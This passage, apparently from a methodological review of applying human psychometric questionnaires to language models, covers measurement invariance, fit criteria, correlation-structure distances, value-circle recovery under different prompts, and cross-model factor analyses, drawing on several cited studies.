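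The first check was easier to pass than the second because every row in the reduced table was also in the full one, which makes agreement more likely. The second check compared tables with no rows in common, but one table held only a fifth of the models, so noise alone could have changed the weaker factors. For both reasons, it is worth asking how much data two "independent" solutions share.

The result also depends on which unit the analyst resamples. In a table with 15 runs of each of 25 models, a random half of the rows will contain some runs of nearly every model, so the two halves are bound to agree. Leaving out whole models, or all models from one developer as Contreras did, is a stricter check. Neither method varies the prompt, so a structure that is stable under resampling can still change when someone rewords the instructions.

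### Measurement invariance

None of these methods shows whether two groups' averages are comparable. That depends on the relation between each question and the underlying dimension. Sühr and colleagues write it as the factor model from the previous section, with an intercept α added:

X = α + λξ + ε

The intercept is the average answer of respondents whose position on the dimension, ξ (xi), is zero. The earlier version had no intercept because it measured every answer as a difference from its average.

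Sühr and colleagues take their definition of measurement invariance from William Meredith (1993). A questionnaire is invariant if respondents with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers in every group. Once ξ is known, knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answers. The groups may be countries, genders, two versions of a prompt, or a simulated sample and the people it imitates.

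In practice, researchers test weaker conditions one after another:

| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern (configural) | which questions load on which factor | whether the same questions belong together |
| Same loadings (metric) | also the size of each loading | how much respondents differ on a dimension, and how dimensions relate to one another |
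| Same intercepts (scalar) | also each question's intercept | the groups' averages on a dimension |

Comparing value structures at the level of dimensions requires equal loadings, and comparing value priorities between groups requires equal intercepts too. Suppose two groups care equally about rules and have the same loadings, but one group's intercept is 3 on a portrait about obeying the law and the other's is 4. The second group will score a point higher on this portrait even though it values rules no more than the first. If the loadings differ, the unit of measurement also differs, since one step on ξ might add a point to the answer in one group and half a point in the other. Meredith's full definition also requires the remainders to behave alike in both groups.

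Sühr and colleagues argue that without such a test, we cannot interpret a model's score on a human questionnaire as we would a person's. They add that the test can fail either because the questionnaire is flawed or because the trait itself is not the same in the two groups.

Passing the test for equal intercepts does not rule out a change in response style. A new prompt might make a model raise its answer to every question on a dimension by one point. If the questions also have equal loadings, the software can reproduce the data perfectly by keeping the intercepts fixed and moving the group's average on ξ. The test then passes, and the change in response style looks like a change in values. The test fails only when the shift affects some questions more than others.

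### The change-in-CFI criterion

To run these tests, the analyst fits a factor model to all the groups at once, first requiring only the same pattern of loadings, then equal loadings, then equal intercepts. Each restriction makes the fit worse, and the analyst has to decide how much worse is too much. A significance test is a poor way to decide because its result depends on the number of rows, and runs of a language model cost so little that a researcher can collect enough to make any trivial difference significant.

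Many researchers look at the comparative fit index (CFI) instead:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the model's predictions are from the data. The degrees of freedom, df, are roughly the value χ² would have if the model were correct, so χ² − df is the excess misfit. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which the questions are all unrelated. In 2002, Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed rejecting a level of invariance if it lowers the CFI by more than 0.01.

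Suppose the baseline has an excess misfit of 10,000. If the two structures share only the pattern, the excess is 400 and the CFI is 0.96. Requiring equal loadings raises the excess to 460 and lowers the CFI to 0.954. This fall of 0.006 is within the rule's limit. Also requiring equal intercepts raises the excess to 700 and lowers the CFI to 0.93, a further fall of 0.024, which exceeds the limit. The analyst may therefore compare relations between dimensions but not averages.

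The rule measures only the change in fit, so a model that fits badly from the start can pass. The CFI also summarizes fit across the whole questionnaire, so in a long one, a few questions that work quite differently between groups may not change it by 0.01. Its baseline depends on how strongly the questions correlate in general, so the same fall may not reflect the same difference in loadings when a simulated sample is far more uniform than a human one. The analysis can also fail to produce a result. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried this check but left it out of their scoring because the factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter scales with the rows of data they had.

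### Self-correlation distance

A simpler approach avoids factors and compares the correlations themselves. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) introduces a measure called self-correlation distance, which compares two tables of correlations between all pairs of questions, one calculated across people and one across runs of a model. The distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the tables, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. For example, if the three pairs formed by three questions correlate at 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 among people and at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 in a model, each pair differs by 0.5. Since every pair appears twice in the table, the distance is √(6 × 0.25) ≈ 1.22.

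Libovický prepared 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. He left out questions about income, health and personal experience, and reworded others so that, for example, "your life" became "human life". He put them to four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5. The prompt asked for either a number alone or step-by-step reasoning followed by a number. He generated the answers with either greedy decoding (equivalent to temperature 0) or sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The human data came from the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China.

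To compare average answers, the study scaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, then averaged the squared differences between the model's means and a country's. Between two countries, this figure ranges from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. The table below shows the results for English prompts and US data. Greedy decoding gives a single set of answers, so the last two columns apply only to sampling. "Strength" is the norm of the model's own correlation table; the same norm for the American data is 1.66.

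| Model and prompt | Squared difference, greedy | Squared difference, sampled | Strength | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| LLaMA 3, reasoning | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, reasoning | 0.188 | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning | 0.130 | 0.125 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
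| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasoning | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.52 | 1.25 |

With reasoning and sampling, the distance between Mistral's averages and American ones was 0.022, as small as that between the United States and another Western country. With greedy decoding, the same model and prompt produced a distance of 0.188, larger than that between any two countries. Judged only by its averages, the setup with the closest match would seem to answer much like Americans, but its structural distance was 1.62, while the distances between human populations range from 0.64 to 0.95.

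Libovický describes this as a paradox in which better averages go with worse structure. Across all setups, languages and countries, the squared difference and the structural distance have a correlation of −0.39. The correlation is −0.37 for LLaMA 3 and −0.66 for Mistral, but slightly positive for EuroLLM and Qwen, so the paradox holds for two of the four models. LLaMA 3 also fell within the human range on at least one comparison, with a distance of 0.93 from China when it answered in English with numbers only.

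The distance seems to depend mostly on how strong the correlations are. In the table, the four setups with the strongest correlations are also the four furthest from the American data. The distances between countries show the same effect. Germany is closer to Iran (0.66) than the United States is to Britain (0.79), although by their averages Germany and Iran are the least alike of all the pairs and the United States and Britain the most. Correlations among answers are weak in both Germany and Iran, so their correlation tables contain only small numbers and cannot be far apart. A model that reproduced the American pattern exactly, but with every correlation doubled, would still be a large distance from the American data. Correlating the entries of the two tables, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did, isolates the pattern because it ignores a uniform difference in strength.

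Larger models also show exaggerated correlations. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, which included models released up to mid-2026, an average of 67 per cent of subscale pairs correlated too strongly to count as distinct, against 33 per cent among the employees. The cause is harder to establish. Libovický asked all the questions in one conversation and treated each conversation as a respondent, so some of the consistency may come from the model's earlier answers influencing its later ones.

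### Noise from few runs

Chance errors in the correlations increase the measured distance between two structures, because the distance squares them and so positive and negative errors can't cancel. With n rows, the correlation between two unrelated questions has a variance of about 1/(n − 1). Suppose that all 143 questions are unrelated both in a model and among Americans, so that the true distance is zero. With 100 runs of the model and the survey's 2,596 American respondents, the measured distance, before any scaling, would be about 14.6. With 1,000 runs it would be 5.3. Under the same assumption, two national samples the size of the American and British ones would be about 4 apart. A model with few runs therefore looks further from Americans than another country does, even if its structure is the same as theirs.

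Libovický found that the squared difference settles after about 100 runs, while a measure comparing whole distributions of answers needs several hundred. Most earlier studies used between one and ten. The paper doesn't report a similar check for the self-correlation distance or the number of runs used to calculate it, so the gap between 1.62 and the human range probably includes some noise. Noise probably doesn't account for all of it, though. If every setup had the same number of runs, each would contain a similar amount of noise, but the strength of LLaMA 3's correlations was as low as 0.67 with German prompts.

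Human samples have the same problem. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored a held-out sample of 53 real employees the same way as the models, its correlation table matched the reference table at only 0.76, below the 0.81 that the best language model reached with 100 rows. For a fair comparison, researchers can draw human samples with the same number of rows as the model's, measure the distances among them, and check whether the model's distance from them falls outside that range.

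## Structures found when one model answers many times

When one model produces every row of the response table, researchers need a way to make the rows differ. They have relied on chance, asked the model to imitate real or invented people, or told it directly to care about a particular value. The structure they recover depends heavily on the method, and the clearest evidence is a comparison of five prompts by Rozen and colleagues.

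### Five prompts, one questionnaire

The study gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Gemma 2 models (9 and 27 billion). Each model answered 300 times per prompt at temperature 0 and another 300 times at 0.7. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old, so the results are out of date. The design is still worth examining because it keeps the model and the questions fixed and changes only the source of variation.

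For each combination of model, prompt and temperature, the researchers correlated the 19 values across the 300 runs, mapped the correlations using multidimensional scaling, and aligned the map with the human one. The table gives the misfit at temperature 0 before the slash and at 0.7 after it. Gemma 2 27B has two gaps at temperature 0, one because some values never varied and one because its replies were unusable.

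| Model | Plain prompt | Surname | Age, gender, job, hobby | Character sketch | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
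| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | – / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.19 | – / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.17 |

At temperature 0, GPT-4's misfit falls from 0.92 with the plain prompt to 0.32 with surnames and 0.23 with value anchors. When 19 randomly scattered points are aligned with a circle, their misfit averages about 0.92 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, and only about one arrangement in twenty scores below 0.8. GPT-4's map under the plain prompt therefore resembled the human circle no more than a random scatter would, and the same is true of Gemini's and the smaller Llama's maps at temperature 0.

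In an earlier version of the paper, Rozen and colleagues say that half the runs used the male form of the questionnaire and half the female form. With the plain prompt at temperature 0, the 300 requests therefore differed only in their pronouns. The map shows the effect of "he" versus "she", plus whatever small technical variation remains at temperature 0, and there is no reason to expect that to look like Schwartz's circle.

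A higher temperature doesn't reliably help. It brought the plain-prompt maps of both Llama models closer to the human circle but moved Gemma 2 9B's map farther from it, from 0.42 to 0.82. With ages, jobs and hobbies in the prompt, it made the results for GPT-4 and Gemini considerably worse. Only value anchoring gave nearly the same results at both temperatures, with differences of at most 0.02.

Anchoring also held up best when the researchers presented the questions to the Llama models one after another instead of all at once. The anchored misfit for the 70-billion-parameter model at temperature 0 rose from 0.10 to 0.14. With character sketches, the change reduced the misfit from 0.37 to 0.20, and with surnames at temperature 0.7, it raised the misfit from 0.44 to 0.69. A study that used only one format could have reached quite different conclusions about the character sketches and surnames.

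The rankings of values were more reliable than the structure, but not in every case. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 ranked obedience to rules first, where people rank it 16th, and caring for close others 18th, where people rank it first. Temperature could also change a ranking. When Gemini answered under surnames, caring for close others fell from third at temperature 0 to 13th at 0.7, while humility rose to second.

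When a model's ranking matches the human one, it can match about as well as one human survey matches another. The researchers' human reference ranking had a rank correlation of 0.79 with one from the European Social Survey, which uses representative samples. Rankings from value anchoring had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 with the same human reference ranking. The paper doesn't compare two human samples on the circle, so it is hard to say whether a second human sample would have a misfit lower than 0.10.

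### How anchoring produces a circle

Rozen and colleagues examined how an anchor such as "obeying all rules and laws" affects the other 18 values. They arranged each run's scores by distance from the anchor around the circle, set the anchored value's score to zero, and averaged over all 19 anchors. The scores fell steadily with distance, were lowest on the far side of the circle, and rose again on the way back. The curve looked like a sine wave in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

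A sine wave of this kind is enough to produce the whole circle. Give each value an angle θ on the circle, and suppose that the score of value i in a run anchored on value a is

mᵢ + A cos(θᵢ − θₐ)

where mᵢ is the score the model gives value i on average and A is the strength of the anchor's effect. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the cosine term averages zero over all runs. The variance of each score is then A²/2, and the covariance of values i and j is (A²/2) cos(θᵢ − θⱼ). Dividing one by the other gives a correlation of

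cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Neighbouring values, about 19 degrees apart on the circle, correlate at 0.95. Values a quarter of the circle apart are uncorrelated, and those on opposite sides correlate at nearly −1. If random variation from run to run is equally large for every value, it weakens all these correlations by the same factor without changing their order.

The result does not depend on the average scores mᵢ. A model could rank power first and benevolence last and still produce a perfect circle under anchoring. Value priorities and value structure are therefore strictly independent here, so neither a good misfit figure nor a good ranking is evidence for the other.

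### What the prompt contributes

An obvious objection is that the researchers created the variation they found, since they told the model to care about 19 values in turn and its answers then varied along those 19 values. The wording invites the same objection because, although the anchors come from a different questionnaire, "making sure you never upset or annoy others" is hardly different from the PVQ-RR portrait of a man to whom it is important "never to annoy anyone".

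Yet the instruction alone would not produce a circle. If a model raised the score of the anchored value and left the other 18 unchanged, every pair of values would correlate at −1/18, or about −0.06, across an equal number of runs for each anchor. All pairs would be equally far apart, so tradition would be no closer to security than to stimulation. The prompt names only one value, and the model has to supply the effect on the rest. This is the best reply to the complaint, and it shows that the models have learned which values people tend to combine. They may have learned this from the language used to talk about values, since Pellert and colleagues found much of the same arrangement in the questionnaire's text.

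The researchers still decide a good deal by choosing the anchors, because this sets the mix of convictions, which in a survey of people comes from the population. If they had used only two anchors, on opposite sides of the circle, every score would depend on which of the two was used, every correlation would be close to +1 or −1, and the circle would collapse into a line. Milder imbalances also change the correlations. For example, two values a quarter of the circle apart, one on either side of openness to change, don't correlate when the anchors are evenly spread. If three quarters of the runs used anchors at the two ends of the axis from openness to conservation, and the rest used the ends of the other axis, the same model would produce a correlation of +0.5 between them.

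The surname prompt is a fairer test because it comes closest to mentioning no values. It reads "Answer as Ms. Garcia" or "Answer as Mr. Schneider", with 60 names from each of five ethnic groups. The jobs and hobbies are less neutral, since the hobbies include volunteer work and going to church. A typical character sketch describes a marketing manager who is passionate about her career and loves her friends and family. With surnames alone, the two Gemma models were within 0.12 to 0.23 of the human circle and GPT-4 was within about 0.3, while Gemini and the smaller Llama were between 0.57 and 0.71 away. Some models' answers were therefore structured much like people's without any hint about values, while others' barely were.

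GPT-4's result with surnames may partly reflect how the scores were centred. Six values had the same average score under this prompt: the two kinds of benevolence, the two kinds of self-direction, tolerance and concern for justice. They all lie on the same stretch of the circle. If GPT-4 gave these values the top rating in almost every run, centring would make them correlate strongly, because each centred score would be 6 minus the run's average. The map would then show a cluster in the right place even though the answers hardly varied. This matters only if the correlations come from centred scores, as is usual in research on values. Repeating the analysis on the uncentred answers would show how much of the fit depends on centring.

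### Runs that differ only by chance

Peereboom and colleagues collected personality data with a design close to the plain prompt, because they did not assign the model a persona. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo the 60 questions of the HEXACO, a questionnaire on six personality traits, and 42 questions on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. They varied only the temperature, drawing it at random between 0 and 1 for each run.

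They began with a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst assigns each question to a factor beforehand. For the 365 people left after quality checks, the six intended HEXACO factors fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.75. For GPT-3.5, the software returned correlations between factors greater than 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. The researchers then derived the factors from the answers instead. In the human sample, questions meant to measure the same trait mostly grouped together. In both GPT models, the first factor grouped the reverse-scored questions, and the only GPT-4 factors that made sense were two very small ones, about honesty and emotionality.

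The answers about dark traits were not even suitable for factor analysis, because too little of their variance was shared between questions. For HEXACO, the researchers collected another 401 runs at each of ten fixed temperatures and found no sensible structure at any of them, so the random temperatures do not explain the earlier results.

Someone who looked only at total scores could have missed these findings. Among people, higher honesty and humility scores go with lower scores on the dark traits, with correlations from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were also negative, at −0.22 to −0.24, which might be mistaken for evidence that the questionnaires work. GPT-3.5's correlations were about +0.4, meaning that higher honesty and humility scores went with higher dark-trait scores.

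In an appendix to their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues report another example of repeated runs, again with a 2023 version of GPT-4. They gave it a 60-question inventory of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and open-mindedness) 100 times at temperature 1. GPT-4 never varied its answer to 18 of the questions, so these had to be excluded. One remaining question, about being inventive, had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 among people. Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in GPT-4's answers to this question and 36 per cent in people's.

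The comparison assumes that one of GPT-4's components corresponds to open-mindedness. The researchers matched components to traits by the questions that loaded most heavily on them. If the components are as jumbled as those Peereboom and colleagues found, the match means little. This makes the figure of 0.25 hard to interpret, but it gives no reason to trust the questionnaire.

These failures do not prove that the models lack stable dispositions. If a person of very firm character filled in the same inventory 400 times, the answers would not show the Big Five structure either. The Big Five describe how people differ from one another, and one person's occasional slips from a 4 to a 5 would not follow that pattern.

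### Personas on a personality questionnaire

Personas should work better, because they give the sets of answers a reason to differ. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Each model answered the same 60-question inventory in the role of 100 different people, each described in a few short statements, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga daily and meditates a lot. In one version the model saw its earlier answers, and in another each question came in a fresh conversation. A third version dropped the personas and fixed the answer to the first question, to see whether the other 59 answers would follow from it. Without personas or a fixed first answer, the models gave the same answer to most questions every time, even at temperature 1.

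None of the models' answers grouped the questions into the five clean sets that people's answers form. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between ordinary and reversed questions. The table shows the results for personas with the earlier answers in view. The one-factor and three-factor columns show averages over the five traits. The three factors are facets of a trait, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion.

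| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst fit in two of the three columns. Its answers to questions about the same trait agree closely, but not in the pattern the questionnaire assumes, and alpha does not detect this mismatch. Sühr and colleagues conclude that such reliability figures are meaningless unless the factor model fits.

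The evidence against GPT-4 is weaker than the general verdict suggests. With one factor per trait, GPT-4 fits as well as people do, and both fall far short of the 0.95 that the researchers require. In the next column, for the three-facet model, the fit rises to 0.90 for people and drops to 0.55 for GPT-4. A drop that large is odd because, if the facets are free to correlate, the one-factor model is a special case of the three-facet model, and allowing more factors should hardly hurt the fit. Either the analysis did not let the facets correlate or the software had trouble with only 100 rows. The human figure in the last column comes from a different Big Five questionnaire, which also weakens the comparison.

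In a separate experiment without personas, the researchers measured the tendency to agree. They recoded the reversed questions of a 50-item inventory and subtracted their average from that of the ordinary questions. Someone who answers consistently scores about zero, and someone who ticks "strongly agree" throughout scores 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. A score of 1.5 could come from averaging 4.0 on statements such as "I am extraverted" and 3.5 on statements such as "I am introverted", before recoding. Very few people in a sample of about a million were that inconsistent. GPT-4 scored higher than 89 per cent of the sample, which is not enough to rule out chance.

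Later work has confirmed this finding on far more models. Meyer and colleagues also tested whether models were misreading the word "not" in reversed questions. When they kept only reversed questions without a negation, the correlations between ordinary and reversed questions changed by no more than 0.08. The models agreed with opposite statements even when both were phrased positively.

The evidence on the missing factors is more mixed. A literature review in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* describes a 2024 study by de Winter and colleagues, who had GPT-4 invent 2,000 personas and averaged ten answers from each to a ten-question Big Five inventory. They found a clear factor structure. The same review reports that Petrov and colleagues (2024) got somewhat human-like results from GPT-4 with generic personas, although the correlations between traits were inflated. Their results with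 detailed demographic profiles were poor. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 came closer to people than the GPT models they tried, and that newer and larger models generally did better.

These results need not contradict one another. A vegan who does yoga and a lorry driver who likes fishing differ in many ways, so the model's associations with each will move several traits together. Five separate factors can appear only if the five traits vary more or less independently across the personas. That may be true of 2,000 character descriptions but not of a hundred lists of hobbies. The researchers who used value anchors built this independence into their design.

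### Invented students and real employees

In its own experiment, *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* had each of five models invent 1,000 students, with a name, age, country and field of study, and fill in a 44-question survey for each student. The survey covers five aspects of learning: how much students value what they learn, their confidence, test anxiety, study strategies and self-regulation. Studies of real pupils mostly find either these five factors or four, with study strategies and self-regulation merged into one.

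The table shows what remained of each model's answers after the faulty ones were removed, and how many factors were chosen for each model. The last column shows whether the survey's four reversed questions loaded in the opposite direction to the others, as they should.

| Model | Students | Factors | CFI of the five-factor model | Reversed questions load oppositely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 882 | 4 | 0.81 | yes |
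| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 893 | 5 | 0.75 | yes |
| Mistral Large | 606 | 5 | 0.78 | no |
| GPT-4o | 984 | 6 | 0.83 | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 965 | 7 | 0.71 | no |

Counting factors is a bad way to compare structures. Claude and Mistral both have five factors, the theoretically correct number, but Mistral's are diffuse and Claude's don't match the five in the theory. One large Claude factor combines valuing the material, study strategies and self-regulation. Confidence and test anxiety have a factor each, and the last two factors are narrow, one about finding the subject interesting and the other about finding it useful. Gemini's four factors also differ from the four that researchers have found among pupils, since they merge three aspects of learning where the human data merge two. GPT-4o has the best CFI but is one of the models that failed to separate the reversed questions.

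Some departures from theory were reasonable. In Claude's data, four questions about rehearsing and copying facts grouped with test anxiety instead of the other study strategies. Anxious students may study this way, or the model may have made the connection because some of the questions contain the word "test". The study did not collect real students' answers to the same survey, so it cannot show whether the models' groupings reflect how students behave or how the questions are worded.

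The invented students' answers were also too predictable. On average, the other four aspects of learning accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in each aspect for Gemini and 68 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers note that real data are far noisier. Gemini's answers varied widely, with standard deviations of about 1.6 to 1.9 on the seven-point scale, while GPT-4o's standard deviations were only 0.5 to 0.7.

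Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's 2026 audit fills this gap. Its models answered as real employees, so neither the experimenter nor the model chose what kinds of people to include. The audit analyses each of its 37 models separately, so it amounts to 37 studies of one model answering repeatedly, many of them on much newer models.

The audit's results on factors are encouraging compared with those for the GPT-4 generation. Most of the models reproduced the factors of work performance better than chance, whereas Sühr and colleagues had found no clean structure in any of their three models. The best model also came closer to the reference correlations than a small group of real employees did, though it had the advantage of more rows of data. The audit used shorter questionnaires and a more lenient criterion, so the improvement may not be entirely due to newer models. Fewer than half of the models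 passed on attitudes to change.

The audited models still exaggerated the correlations between subscales, as Libovický's small models and the invented students did. This may be tolerable for a researcher who wants to know which questions belong together. It is a more serious problem for anyone studying trade-offs, because exaggerating every correlation makes mild tensions between values look like strong conflicts.

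## Structures found across many models

When each row of the response table is a different model, the factors describe how the models differ and leave out what they share. Han et al. (2025) tested 44 models in *Value Portrait* and found that the models gave high priority to benevolence, security and self-direction, and less to tradition, power and achievement. Factors computed across these models would not show this shared ranking.

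Such factors also don't show how any one model is organised. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the internal representations of about 240 character traits within each of three open models. In all three, the main dimension ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive. That dimension might not appear in a comparison of the models' questionnaire answers, because all three could answer equally conscientiously. A factor found across models could also match nothing inside any of them. According to a review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), larger models and those with more training in acceptable behaviour generally score higher on socially desirable dimensions. Differences in training could therefore shift many answers together and produce such a factor.

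### Fifty models and 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues ran the broadest study of this kind, with 50 models from 16 providers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The 45 questionnaires cover personality, anxiety, empathy, well-being and social attitudes, and one is a version of Schwartz's values survey. The researchers sent each item in a separate request.

The researchers first reduced each questionnaire to one score so that long questionnaires would not dominate the analysis. They extracted the questionnaire's factors or components, kept the first, and used its loadings to weight and sum each model's answers. They then standardised the scores and ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table of 50 rows and 45 columns.

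The first component accounts for 47.1 per cent of the variance, the second for 12.0 and the third for 6.8. In a table of this size with unrelated columns, the first three would account for about 8, 7 and 6 per cent by chance. The first component is far too large to be noise, while the third barely exceeds the chance level. Of the 45 questionnaire scores, 32 correlate with the first component at more than 0.5, positively or negatively, and the scores for empathy, mindfulness and difficulty in regulating emotions do so at more than 0.9. A model's results on these three questionnaires are therefore largely redundant.

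Models from the same provider can score very differently on this component. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.3, the lowest of all. These gaps are roughly 2.8 and 2.6 times the standard deviation across the 50 models, which is about 4.6. They are unlikely to be due to chance. Although models gave the same answer to a repeated question only 70.5 per cent of the time, their averages over the 35 questions shared by two questionnaires correlated at 0.915.

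### Inner experience, good manners or agreement

Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the "Pinocchio dimension" and interpret it partly as a model's readiness to claim inner experience. To test this, they asked three psychology interns, who did not know the hypothesis, to rate 300 questionnaire items on six properties, including how far the item concerns a person's inner life and how favourably agreeing with it would portray the respondent. The researchers then used the ratings to predict how strongly each item correlates with the component.

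In a regression that included all six properties, the standardised coefficients were +0.23 for inner-life content and −0.41 for social desirability. The other four could not be distinguished from zero. High-scoring models thus tend to give higher ratings to statements about inner life and to unflattering statements. For example, the item "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" is unflattering and about inner life, and it correlates with the component at +0.82.

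A general tendency to agree may also be part of the explanation. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from a single questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, which measure sensitivity to reward and threat. In the original version, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me", so a low number indicates agreement. If the researchers kept that scale without reversing the numbers, the models that agreed with these seven items also agreed with the items at the positive end. But agreement can't be the whole explanation, because high-scoring models gave lower ratings to a statement about usually remaining calm, which comes from another questionnaire.

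Across the 289 items that had both ratings and a correlation with the component, the six ratings together explain 22.1 per cent of the variation in those correlations. This is variation between items, so the figure does not show how much of the difference between models is due to inner experience and social desirability. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise.

### Answering as a typical human

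The neutral prompt did not specify who was answering. In a second condition, the researchers told the models to respond as an average human being and not as an AI. If models differ in how readily they claim experiences, their answers should differ less when they describe someone else's experiences.

On a typical item, the variance between models was about 61 per cent lower under the human prompt than under the neutral one. Some of the largest falls were on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but two were on items from the values survey. Models' answers to "I seek out pleasure in life" varied about 16 times as much under the neutral prompt as under the human one, and those to "I value my creativity and individuality" 13 times as much. A low hedonism score may therefore mean only that a model declines to claim pleasure, not that it gives pleasure a low priority.

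Asking 50 models to describe the same average person would make their answers more alike on almost any subject. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore checked whether particular items were affected more than others. When they split the models into random halves, the order of items by relative fall in variance was similar in both halves, with an average correlation of 0.58. Items with larger falls also tended to lose more of their loading on their questionnaire's main factor, but the correlation was weak (−0.22). These results support the interpretation but don't rule out others.

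The paper does not report the size of the first component under the human prompt, so it is unclear whether the dominant dimension survives there. It does survive under a third prompt, in which models were asked to answer as themselves, using whatever in their processing corresponds to the human experience. The first component then accounts for 41.3 per cent of the variance. However, the models' order under this prompt correlated at only 0.48 with their order under the neutral prompt, on a score that emphasises the items most affected by the human prompt.

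### How much this reveals about values

The study's main weakness on value structure is that it keeps only one score per questionnaire. The values survey yielded three factors, but the study kept only the first, which explains 20 per cent of the variance in the survey's 30 items. If some models favour openness and others conservation, that difference could be in the two discarded factors.

On some questionnaires, few models answered every question. The loadings for an anxiety inventory are based on nine models. Only two models completed the coping questionnaire, and the final analysis used zeros in place of the other 48 scores.

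In research on ability tests, the share of variance explained by the first component varies considerably between studies. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent for 19 models on five tests, but an earlier study it cites found 66 per cent for 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models, and it treats a sample of more than 100 models as a requirement for valid factor analysis. The studies also used different tests, so the number of models is not the only possible reason for the variation. Still, the figure of 47.1 per cent is best read as describing these 50 models and these questionnaires.

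### Five factors from models' own text

Researchers can avoid self-description by examining what models write for users. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, adapted an old idea from personality research, that the differences people care about leave words in their language. Earlier researchers searched dictionaries for such words. Ye and colleagues searched text produced by language models and automated every step:

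1. One model extracted short value-laden statements from existing collections of model output, and another named the values behind them. After adding a list of values from an earlier study and removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 123 values.
2. A model wrote a question for each value in the voice of a user seeking advice, for instance on whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well.
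3. Thirty-three models answered all 123 questions under each of 21 prompts.
4. A further model scored the replies on every value, a technique that an overlapping team had introduced in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2025).
5. A principal component analysis of the scores produced five factors.

| Factor | Values with high loadings | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
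| Social responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | 0.72 |

These factors come from a table of 693 rows, each pairing one model with one prompt. Of the 21 prompts, one was neutral, one concerned animal welfare, and 19 were the value anchors used by Rozen and colleagues, reworded to describe an AI assistant that desires, for example, to obey all rules and laws. The correlations therefore mix differences between models with differences caused by the prompts.

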